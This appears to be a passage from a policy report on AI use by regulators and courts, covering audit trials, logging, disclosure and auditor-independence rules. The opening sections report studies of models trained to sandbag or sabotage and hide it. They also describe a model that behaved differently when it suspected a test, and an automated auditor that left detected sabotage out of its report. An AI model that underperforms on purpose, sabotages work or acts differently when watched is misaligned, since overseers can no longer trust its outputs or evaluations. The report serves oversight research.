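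In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor looked for hidden behaviours in 56 models. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra audit 24 flawed models, which were much simpler programs that predict how stroke patients will fare.

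| Exercise | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Outputs and internal workings; 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Second phase, same models | Permission to train the models as well; 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person reviewing an automated auditor's results; two hours | 5 of 5 |
| Automated auditor alone | Conversations with the models | 1 of 3 saboteurs surfaced |
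| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic access | Chat only | About 37% success |
| With the best tools | Chat plus software that generates varied prompts | Above 50% |
| Liu and Yang | The model's predictions only | Flaw found in 23 of 24 models |

The results depend heavily on whether anyone was working against the auditors. Anthropic's researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas the first team at the AI Security Institute set out to defeat the second team, the auditors. In the first phase, those auditors also wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With only five models and one team of auditors, the institute's exercise can't provide a reliable detection rate, but it shows that a competent team can do worse than guessing even after weeks of work.

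The auditor in Liu and Yang's trial scored high, but its instructions told it which three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The auditor also reported much else, and of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the feature was real but small. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditor make up to ten guesses about each model and counted a success if any was right, which a regulator could not do before accusing a supplier.

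The automated auditor in Anthropic's exercise made the same mistake as the AI in the invented safety review. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall report for two of the three saboteurs. A person found the sabotage by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

More access generally helped auditors find flaws. One group of models in Sheshadri and colleagues' collection subtly argued against AI regulation, a flaw an AI regulator would badly want to find. The auditor never found it through chat alone, but found it 88% of the time with a tool that reads a model's internal activity. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. A regulator that runs an open-weight model in-house can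 give its red team that access, but one that rents a hosted model usually can't. This is another reason to run models in-house, at least for bodies that can hire people who know how to use that access.

Testers must also consider whether the model suspects that a planted case is a test, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in the AI Security Institute's evaluation. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its catch rate will be higher in tests than in daily work. Planted cases should therefore be as close to real ones as possible and run on the system that officials use. The unit can also compare its results with errors found later in real decisions.

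### Whether any oversight body has such a unit

No regulator, court or audit office seems to have announced a permanent unit that covertly tests its own AI-assisted work, though some may have one they haven't disclosed. The TSA's inspection office is similar in form because it tests the agency's own screeners, equipment and procedures, but those tests concern airport security. GAO does useful quality checks on its own AI system, Galileo, but doesn't use them to try to make the system fail.

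The AI Security Institute's exercise is probably the nearest example. The Institute, a public body, had some of its staff try to defeat its own methods for testing AI, and it published the result when they succeeded. But the exercise was a single research project, and no official had to change anything because of it.

A regulator with three reviewers would find it hard to justify two full-time testers, who would cost $400,000 a year at the $200,000 each assumed earlier. Several regulators could share a unit, or an inspector general or national audit office could test all the regulators' AI. An outside unit would need a legal right to see prompts, outputs and logs. Roth complained in 2015 that a Justice Department memorandum let the bodies under audit decide what inspectors general could see. The AI contract must also permit the tests, because suppliers often restrict attempts to bypass a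 model's safeguards.

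## Disclosing and recording AI assistance

Outside testers, courts hearing appeals, and journalists who suspect that a chatbot wrote a decision can examine an oversight body's prompts, outputs and logs only if the body has kept them. Calls for "transparency" about AI tend to conflate four duties, and a body can meet one while neglecting the rest.

| Duty | Who can use it | What for | What it leaves out |
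|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Legislators, journalists, researchers | Finding out which bodies depend on which suppliers | What happened in any particular case |
| Notice in the decision | The people affected, and anyone who reads it | Learning that AI played a part, and asking for more | Whether AI changed the result |
| Internal log | The body, its red team, inspectors, a court with access | Reconstructing what officials asked and read | The public can't see it |
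| Disclosure to the parties | The parties and their experts | Challenging a finding before it becomes final, or on appeal | Anyone outside the case |

In the hypothetical safety filing case, a public-interest group could learn from a register which company's model the regulator uses, and from a notice that the model had summarised this filing. Someone would have to see the log to find out that the summary left out page 412, and the group could use that fact on appeal only if the regulator or a court disclosed it.

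### What a useful log entry contains

Each request to the model gets its own entry. For the summary of the filing, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and user | 3 March, 10:14, official B |
| Model and version | The supplier's full version name, or a fingerprint of the weights if the model runs in-house |
| Settings | Randomness 0.2, web search off |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, version 12, plus the official's request for a ten-page summary |
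| Documents supplied | A fingerprint of the 600-page file, and a list of the pages that reached the model |
| Output | The full summary, before anyone edited it |
| Human changes | Official B cut two paragraphs, added one, and opened pages 30 to 44 of the filing |
| Use | Attached to section 4 of the draft decision |

Regulators can easily forget to record which pages of a document the model received. Many systems search a long document and pass only some passages to the model. If the model missed something because it never received the page, the regulator needs to fix its search software, because a better model would miss it too.

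Storing the log costs almost nothing. The 300 officials in the earlier cost example make 1.38 million requests a year. At 21,000 tokens each and about four characters per token, the text comes to roughly 116 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The main expenses are restricting access to the log and reviewing it before disclosure. The regulator should also send a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's entries to another institution, such as the national audit office, so that nobody can rewrite an entry without detection after a decision goes wrong.

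### When an update changes the result

Suppose the officials use version A of the supplier's model to summarise the filing in week two, and the summary includes the failed safeguard. The supplier then replaces version A with version B. In week five the developer corrects a table on page 530, so the officials upload the whole filing again. The new summary omits the failed safeguard, and the officials base their decision on it.

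When the public-interest group appeals, an investigator can use the log as follows:

1. *Compare the two entries.* The prompts and settings match. The fingerprints of the two files differ, but a page-by-page comparison shows that only page 530 changed. The model version also changed.
2. *Run the corrected filing on both versions.* Outputs vary from run to run, so a single attempt proves little. In ten runs each, version A mentions the failure nine times and version B once. If the versions were equally likely to mention it, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.1% of the time.
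3. *Check what people did.* Nobody opened page 412 after the second summary, and nobody compared it with the first.

The investigator can now say that the update probably removed the failure from the summary and that no official put it back. But to find out whether the regulator would have decided differently, officials would have to reconsider the decision with page 412 in front of them.

The second step is often impossible with a hosted model. The supplier may have retired version A, or changed its safety filters and hidden instructions without changing the version name. Answers can also vary with how busy the servers are. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight model with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The company traced this to the way servers group requests from different users, and got 1,000 identical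 answers after rewriting the software. A regulator with an in-house model could make the same change, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the supplier to make it.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) similarly notes that, in an audit, administrators can trace an odd database result step by step, whereas an AI system's suggestion may be hard to explain or reproduce. Governments have been slow to deal with this. When a member of the UK parliament asked in June 2025 how the government ensured reproducibility, the minister's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), cited general guidance on accountability and the transparency register, neither of which keeps old models available.

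Even without the old model, the log preserves the summary that the officials read. Nobody can establish why the summary omitted the failure, but an appeal court can see that it did, and that would be enough for many appeals.

A regulator that keeps its log in its AI supplier's cloud can also expose its thinking to the supplier. The supplier of a hosted model already receives the prompts, but the log also contains officials' edits, which show which of the model's points they rejected. The regulator should keep the log on its own machines and have the supplier delete its copies of the prompts. A court can still prevent that deletion. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. The order exempted OpenAI's enterprise customers but covered ordinary accounts, including any that officials used for work.

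### Caputo's dossier

American agencies must already compile a record of the information and reasons behind a decision, which courts can review. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes extending that record to AI. The argument starts from what Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need expertise to handle complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Lawmakers and judges responded by adding procedures, and there are now so many that they too are hard to follow. Caputo hopes that AI can make oversight easier, if the law makes the AI itself open to inspection.

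The first part of the proposal is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would have to compile whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on for making rules or deciding cases. It has nine elements:

| Element | What the AI regulator would have to record |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | That the model summarises filings and drafts decisions, and how often officials depart from its drafts |
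| Data | What is known about the training data, and which files the system processes |
| Performance | Error rates on suitable tasks, broken down by type of case |
| Stress tests | Attempts to fool the system, the weaknesses found, and why the regulator went ahead despite any it couldn't fix |
| Monitoring | How it will notice declining performance, and what triggers a review |
| Explanation and tracing | What anyone can reconstruct about a single output, and the limits of that |
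| Change log | Each update, with the reason for it |
| Governance | The named officials who own the system and may change it |
| Supplier constraints | Audit rights, access to data, ease of switching, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

An agency would write a longer dossier for a system that recommends denying disability benefits than for one that sorts the post. The dossier would become part of the official record, so a losing party could argue in court that the agency had tested its system badly or ignored a known weakness. If a supplier claims trade secrecy, the agency would have to say what the dossier leaves out and why. A judge could order confidential disclosure to the court and the challenger's experts.

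### The trigger for material changes

Caputo's second proposal covers updates to the AI model. An agency must usually consult the public before it changes a rule. Replacing the model that applies the rule leaves the wording the same but may change who gets benefits. Requiring full consultation for every update would keep agencies from updating their models, so Caputo would require extra steps only for a *material* change, one that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned.

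An agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects if an update to its AI system showed any of four signs. The rate of approvals may shift by more than a threshold set in advance. The system may start to rely on different factors, for example medical evidence instead of work history. It may treat one group worse, even if it becomes more accurate overall. Or the agency may move to a fundamentally different kind of model. Caputo argues that if an update alters the standard the agency applies in practice, the agency has amended its rule and must go through the normal process for amending one.

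A benefits agency could test for this by running 300 closed claims through both versions. If the new version rejected 20 claims that the old one approved, and approved 5 that the old one rejected, the approval rate would fall by 5 percentage points. If each changed decision were equally likely to help or hurt the claimant, a split that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. With a threshold of 3 points, the agency would have to announce the change.

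An AI regulator that decides only a handful of filings a year has too few decisions for its approval rate to be meaningful. It could instead apply the trigger to its old yes-or-no questions and treat a rise in missed safety failures as material. Either way, the agency has to know when the model has been updated. With a hosted model, it has to rerun its tests on a schedule rather than rely on the supplier to report updates.

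### Deference to audit

The third proposal, which Caputo calls deference to audit, covers how courts would review agency decisions that rely on AI. Judges can't evaluate a neural network, and if they ask the agency to explain its AI's output, the explanation may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached that output. The court would instead check whether the agency had its system properly examined. If the agency has compiled the dossier, tested and stress-tested the system, monitored it, logged its changes and obtained independent verification, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not simply by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

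Caputo would combine three kinds of auditor: units inside each agency, outside bodies (such as GAO, the inspectors general and CAISI), and a central office that reviews the systems with the greatest effects. The central office might sit in the White House budget office. That would be an awkward place to audit a supposedly independent regulator's tools, particularly since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to protect such regulators from being removed by the president.

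When a court finds a failure, Caputo would often have it send the matter back to the agency without cancelling every decision that involved the system, because cancelling them all could leave millions of people waiting. The court might still have to cancel the decisions if the system had systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.

The proposal gives agencies a good reason to test their AI, which current law mostly fails to do. Its weakness is that an audit measures a system's average performance, which doesn't show whether the system worked properly in the one decision under appeal. The regulator's model could pass every audit with a 95% score and still leave page 412 out of its summary. The public-interest group would then face a court inclined to trust the system, and would need the log of that summary to show what went wrong. The dossier covers what can be reconstructed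 about individual outputs, but Caputo doesn't specify what records an agency must keep for each one. Deference to audit would be safer if courts granted it only to agencies that can also produce a complete log for the case in dispute.

Caputo anticipates the complaint that the dossier is yet more paperwork, and responds that the proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, the dossier is "another sediment layer" and the proposal fails. Caputo gives three reasons for optimism: checking work generally costs less than producing it, auditors can standardise and automate their work across many systems, and people can compare audit results with what later happens.

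It is unclear whether the proposal will pass. Checking the Riemann proof certainly took fewer resources than producing it, but there is no equivalent of Lean for checking a safety filing. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor is also evidence against the proposal. There is no agreed measure of a model's complexity, so a supporter and a critic could disagree about the result even when looking at the same audit bills.

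The cost per decision also depends on how many decisions an audit covers. Assuming the first audit costs $150,000 and each of four updates costs $30,000, a year's auditing costs $270,000. A benefits agency with 100,000 claims would pay $2.70 per claim. An AI regulator with three filings would pay $90,000 per filing, about the cost of having three officials review one. Small regulators would have to share audits of the same model, with each testing only what is specific to its own work.

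### Public registers in the United States and Britain

Agencies' record with a much simpler duty, listing their AI systems, gives some idea of how they would handle a dossier. The US inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that agencies classed as "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Government Executive reports growth of 105% since 2024, and Brookings reports 69%. They start from different totals for 2024, and Brookings' percentages imply that its total is the higher, at about 2,130.

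An agency has to report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for each high-impact use, which amounts roughly to a short version of Caputo's dossier. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. FedScoop also noted that agencies differ widely in how many uses they class as high-impact. The best argument for Caputo's approach is that agencies that leave a White House budget office form incomplete will probably leave a dossier incomplete too, unless a court can count the omissions against them.

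The definitions exclude many of the ways an oversight body might use AI. Until 2025, agencies had to give details of systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Now a use is high-impact only if AI is the "principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said that AI was not the principal basis. An official who signs a decision drafted from an AI summary would give the same reason for not classing that use as high-impact.

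Agencies also don't have to list every use of ordinary commercial software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls that impracticable and lets them certify that such uses exist instead, unless the uses are high-impact. Together these rules would probably let a regulator review a 600-page safety filing with a hosted chatbot without listing that use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt altogether. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department says it has withheld some information from its inventory.

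The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool and its effect on decisions, in November 2021. Even after ministers announced that the standard would become compulsory for departments, the register of these records had only nine entries, according to Global Government Forum's *AI in the public sector*. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by 2026 the register had 125 entries and departments had met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025. The target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, which do much of the regulating.

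Making funding conditional on disclosure seems to have helped more than urging departments to disclose. Ian Murray, the responsible minister, said in February 2026 that the standard is government policy and not law, but that a team asking for a budget for such a tool must commit to publishing a record before it gets the funds (in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). That works for a large purchase but would miss a free chatbot, or one bundled with office software the department already owns. The British definition is otherwise the better one for oversight bodies, because *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* covers tools with "a significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, which would include the summary of the filing.

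### Notices that tell people something

Public registers don't reach most of the people affected by a decision. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know that AI is used in ways that affect them. A notice in the decision would tell them, but bodies that must publish notices tend to settle on a bland sentence. Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, many were hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

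A useful notice would say exactly how the regulator used AI. For example, it might say that the regulator used a named version of a named company's model to summarise the filing and draft sections 3 to 5, that officials read pages 1 to 120 in full, and that the parties can ask for the summary. A notice that says only "Staff may have used AI tools in preparing this decision" is true of nearly every office, so it doesn't help readers. Specific statements can also be checked against the log, so a regulator that copies last month's notice risks being shown to be wrong.

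### Prompts as public records

In the United States, disputes over AI in rulemaking have made prompts a legal issue. The Transportation Department plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and its general counsel has said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." Skerry quotes this with alarm in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry also makes a narrower legal argument that doesn't depend on that view. Courts already expect agencies to explain the computer models behind their rules, so an agency may have to explain how its AI was designed, how staff prompted it and how they checked the answers, which it could not do if it had deleted the prompts.

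AI prompts have already mattered in one court case. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that the public found out only because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. The prompt revealed more than any formal explanation would have, because it showed how little reasoning the staff had asked for. On a panel that discussed the case, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that agencies have long used software to sort public comments, which contractors used to do with photocopies and scissors. Few people would want a log of every such task, but there is a stronger case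 for recording how AI was used in the grant cancellations, because they were final decisions about particular people's money.

Journalists have obtained officials' chatbot records without suing. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used the UK's freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, reporters in Washington State used the state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

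Such requests succeed only if somebody has kept the records. US federal law defines a record by its content and purpose, whatever its form, so a prompt can count as one. But the National Archives lets agencies destroy short-lived working material once they no longer need it, and an official could easily put prompts in that category. Challengers generally have six years to sue over a federal regulation, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision that period starts only when the regulation harms them. A sensible rule would require agencies to keep prompts and outputs that contributed to a decision for as long as anyone can challenge that decision, and let them delete the rest after a few months.

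An AI regulator also has to keep its prompts from the developer while a case is open. Disclosing all the prompts even after the case closes would help the developer write its next filing to satisfy the same questions. The regulator could give the parties the AI's summary and the model version once it has decided the case, and let a judge or an independent expert see the prompts in confidence.

### Judges

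In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The errors included invented quotations and people who had nothing to do with the case. The judges told the Senate that their staff had used generative AI. Both replaced the faulty rulings on the public docket, which led Senator Chuck Grassley to ask whether this might look like hiding the mistakes. The judges answered that leaving flawed rulings there would be wrong and that the court clerks still had the originals, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

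The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes what the judges changed. Wingate now has a second person review every draft and requires staff to attach printed copies of the cases the draft cites. Neals banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI and added several levels of review. These are sensible checks on accuracy, but a litigant would not learn from any of them that AI had helped write a ruling.

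The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025 that suggests judges consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed". Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the courts declined to share the guidance. The office also told Grassley that it did not systematically track such incidents nationally, according to its letter, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In September 2026 the head of the judiciary's AI task force said that further guidance might come within a year, according to InternetUA's account of a Reuters report.

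A judge told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own AI policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 24.1% had no official AI policy for their staff. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, or those with something to hide less likely.

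Many of the same courts require lawyers to be open about their use of AI. The UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) explains that a growing number of American judges have issued orders on AI in court filings, and that disclosure is one of the issues these orders raise. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns that local rules may also require judges to disclose their own use.

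Other jurisdictions have made clearer choices. In 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, reproduced a conversation with ChatGPT in a ruling about an autistic child's medical costs. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and held that judges who use such tools must say so and explain how, so that the parties can contest it. Under guidance in England and Wales, judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary instead explains its practice across the whole system in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026. California's courts require disclosure only when AI produced all of something they give to the public.

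The English position rests on the secrecy of deliberation. Judges don't publish their clerks' memos because they need to try out bad arguments in private, and because a losing party would search every draft for grounds to appeal. These are good reasons to keep prompts confidential, but weaker reasons to conceal that AI was used at all, because a clerk works for the court and an AI company doesn't. If the company or one of its competitors is a party, the other side needs to know that the court used the company's AI.

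Brazil's rule is a sensible compromise. Under a 2025 resolution of its National Council of Justice, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the AI's use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The Kerala High Court in India also requires courts to record each use of AI and how people verified the results. Brazil's rule would be even better if judges had to tell the parties whenever the AI's supplier had an interest in the case.

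### Trust and concealment

Judges and regulators may worry that disclosing AI use will reduce public trust in them, and the evidence suggests that it can. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people trusted others less when those others disclosed that they had used AI. Rewording the disclosure didn't remove the effect, but trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. Participants judged groups such as teachers, applicants and businesses, so the results may not apply to courts. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that in March 2026 the UK government evaluated how well the records in its register increase public understanding and trust. That evaluation could provide more direct evidence.

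Lower trust is sometimes warranted, as when a regulator lets a model draft its decisions and nobody checks them. For a body that does check, the experiments suggest that staying silent about AI use is risky, because silence preserves trust only while nobody finds out. The two federal judges' errors came to light because the losing side read the rulings closely.

The penalty for honesty also gives officials a reason to hide their use of AI. If the regulator's approved model logs every prompt, a nervous official will instead use a public chatbot on their phone, where the regulator can't see the prompts. Such covert use is hard to catch, as the machine learning conference's organisers found. Automatic logging helps because it doesn't rely on officials to remember or admit how they used AI. Managers should also treat an official who reports using an unapproved tool much more leniently than one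 who conceals it, and should not use the logs to measure how hard people work.

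## Rules borrowed from auditor independence

A regulator can tell the losing party in its decision that an interested company supplied the AI, but this disclosure doesn't stop the regulator from using that company's model. Rules for company auditors forbid comparable ties outright. Lawmakers have tightened these rules for decades and researchers have tried to measure whether they work, so oversight bodies that use AI can borrow a lot from them.

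An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks whether a company's published accounts are fair. The company pays the auditor's fees, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The state funds an AI regulator, but if the regulator uses a developer's model to read filings, it depends on that developer in a similar way.

### The US and European rules

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Under its general standard, an auditor is not independent if it can't exercise "objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it can't. The standard covers independence in fact and in appearance. To apply it, the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor check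 its own work, or has the auditor act as the client's manager or advocate.

Rule 2-01 also restricts specific ties:

- *Investments.* Nobody on the audit may own shares in the client, and neither may their spouses or dependants.
- *Other services.* The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other things. An auditor that had built the accounting software would be checking its own work.
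- *Contingent fees.* The client may not pay a fee that depends on the result.
- *Partner rotation.* The partner who leads the audit must leave it after five years and stay away for another five. So must the partner who reviews it.
- *Cooling-off.* A member of the audit team generally has to wait about a year before taking a senior financial job at the client, or the whole firm loses its independence. Someone who moves the other way may not help audit any period in which they worked for the client.

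Many of these restrictions date from the collapse of the American energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, after Enron complained, Andersen removed from Enron work an in-house expert who had objected to the company's accounting. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen, which had shredded documents, lost its clients and collapsed. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which wrote the ban on most of these services into law, tightened partner rotation and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, who had until then largely policed themselves.

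The European Union went further in rules that have applied since June 2016. A listed company must change its audit firm, not just the partner, after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 if it uses two auditors jointly. Fees for permitted non-audit services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. With a steady audit fee of $25 million, Andersen could have earned at most $17.5 million a year from other work for Enron. If a client provides more than 15% of a firm's income three years in a row, the client's audit committee must consider extra safeguards. If this continues, the committee must decide whether the firm may stay, for two more years at most.

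### Applying the rules to a regulator's AI

The US rule that seems closest to the AI problem bans an auditor from having a direct business relationship with its client, but makes a large exception when the auditor is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". An auditor of Microsoft can write its report in Microsoft Word, which is uncontroversial because Word doesn't influence the conclusions. An AI regulator that rents a developer's chatbot at the normal price would presumably qualify for the same exception, even though the chatbot would be summarising that developer's filing. A regulator that borrows the audit rules would have to drop this exception for any tool that can affect its judgement.

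| Audit rule | Equivalent for a regulator that reviews AI developers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| No shares in the client | Officials on a case own no shares in the developer | Yes |
| No contingent fees | The developer offers no discount, credits or early access that depends on the decision | Yes |
| No checking of one's own work | The developer's model takes no part in reviewing the developer's filing | Yes, if the ban also covers models derived from it |
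| Cooling-off | Officials wait before joining a developer they reviewed, and its former staff stay off its cases | Yes |
| Limits on other services | The regulator refuses free training, engineers and computing from the developer | Yes, though here the services flow from the overseen company to the overseer |
| Partner rotation | The regulator periodically changes the model that reads a developer's filings | Only with changes |
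| 15% fee threshold | The regulator limits how much essential work relies on one supplier | Only with changes |
| Firm rotation | The regulator replaces its supplier altogether | No, if no other supplier has a good enough model |

The ban on self-review is probably the most useful rule to borrow. In the invented case, the developer may well have drafted its 600-page filing with its own model. If the same model then summarises the filing for the officials, the developer is partly checking its own work. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the ban should also cover models closely related to the developer's model and, where the regulator can identify them, models trained on its outputs.

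The rule on rotating audit partners needs to change for AI models. A new partner brings different habits to the accounts. A supplier may replace its model several times a year, but each version reflects many of the same training choices, so an update is a poor substitute for a new partner. The regulator would have to switch to another company's model. Even that model may share many of the old one's errors, so the regulator could first measure how much their errors overlap, as it would for a panel.

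The fee threshold also needs a different measure, because a regulator depends on a supplier's tool rather than on a client's fees. A cap on spending wouldn't prevent that dependence, since even a cheap chatbot can be indispensable. The regulator could instead list its essential tasks and count how many it couldn't finish on time without a particular supplier. If it couldn't finish eight out of ten, it depends too heavily on that supplier.

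No version of the rules helps when there is only one possible supplier. Banks and their supervisors wanted Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 because they had no equivalent. A rule barring supervisors from using it would have protected their independence but left them uninformed. Auditing has a milder version of this problem, since most large multinational companies can realistically choose among only four firms. When there is only one supplier, a regulator might allow the conflicted model for one narrow task, disclose that it did, and have people check the result without AI. The regulator should describe this as an exception to the rule.

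### Whether the audit rules work

The evidence that non-audit fees corrupt audits is weaker than the Enron case suggests. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson published a study of 3,074 US companies' disclosures from early 2001. Companies that paid their auditor relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, and their managers adjusted earnings more through accounting estimates. A year later Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew found that most of the association disappeared when they measured fees and adjustments differently.

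Tests of other outcomes also found little evidence that non-audit fees compromised auditors. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied 1,158 financially distressed companies and found no sign that auditors with large non-audit fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar ones that didn't. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor knew the business better.

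These studies compare companies that chose how much to buy from their auditor, so hidden differences between them could mask a real effect. There is also some evidence that the hope of future work matters more than current fees. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne found signs of weaker audits before 2002 at companies that bought much more from their auditor the next year. These signs largely disappeared after the reforms. An AI regulator that hopes for early access to a developer's next model is in a similar position.

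A stronger justification for the bans is that non-audit fees can make an audit look compromised to outsiders. In 2012 Jaime Schmidt found that, after a company corrected its accounts, its auditor was more likely to be sued if the company had paid it high non-audit fees. Lawyers evidently expected judges and juries to find the fees suspicious. A developer that lost a case would surely cite the regulator's dependence on a rival's AI to raise the same suspicion.

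Research on rotation is divided too. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese data on the corrections that auditors demand before a company publishes its accounts, and found that these were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. But Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz analysed the PCAOB's data on US audits and found little evidence that audits get worse during a partner's term or that a new partner's fresh look improves them.

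Since the 1970s, Italy has required companies to change audit firms at least every nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that the outgoing firm charged 7% more than normal in its final year. The new firm charged 16% less than the old one, although it worked 17% more hours than normal, and raised its fees later. The quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. However, a 2016 study of Italian companies by Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors were stricter in their last three-year term, when they could not be reappointed. Rotation seems to make auditors more willing to challenge a company in their final term, but it also seems to leave new auditors less well informed at first.

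The US never adopted firm rotation. The PCAOB raised the idea in 2011, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it, and the board dropped it.

France requires listed companies to have two auditors who share the work and sign one opinion, an arrangement much like a panel of two AI models. Jere Francis, Chrystelle Richard and Ann Vanstraelen found in 2009 that French companies had fewer signs of inflated earnings when one of their auditors was from the four largest firms, and fewer still when both were. But all these companies had two auditors, so the result is about the size of the firms and can't show that two auditors are better than one. Denmark provides that comparison because it stopped requiring joint audits in 2005. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen found that the Danish requirement had raised fees without a measurable gain in quality. In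 theory, joint audits can do harm if one auditor relies on the other to do the work.

The Chinese result suggests how an AI regulator could change models, since the benefit came around the handover, when somebody had a reason to look again. When the regulator compares the old and new models before a switch, it could include the developer's last filing and have an official examine every difference between the models' results. If a specialist needs four weeks to test the new model and adapt the prompts, the change costs about $15,000 at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier. The Italian results are another reason to switch between filings, since officials need time to learn what the new model tends to miss.

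### Audit firms that sell AI

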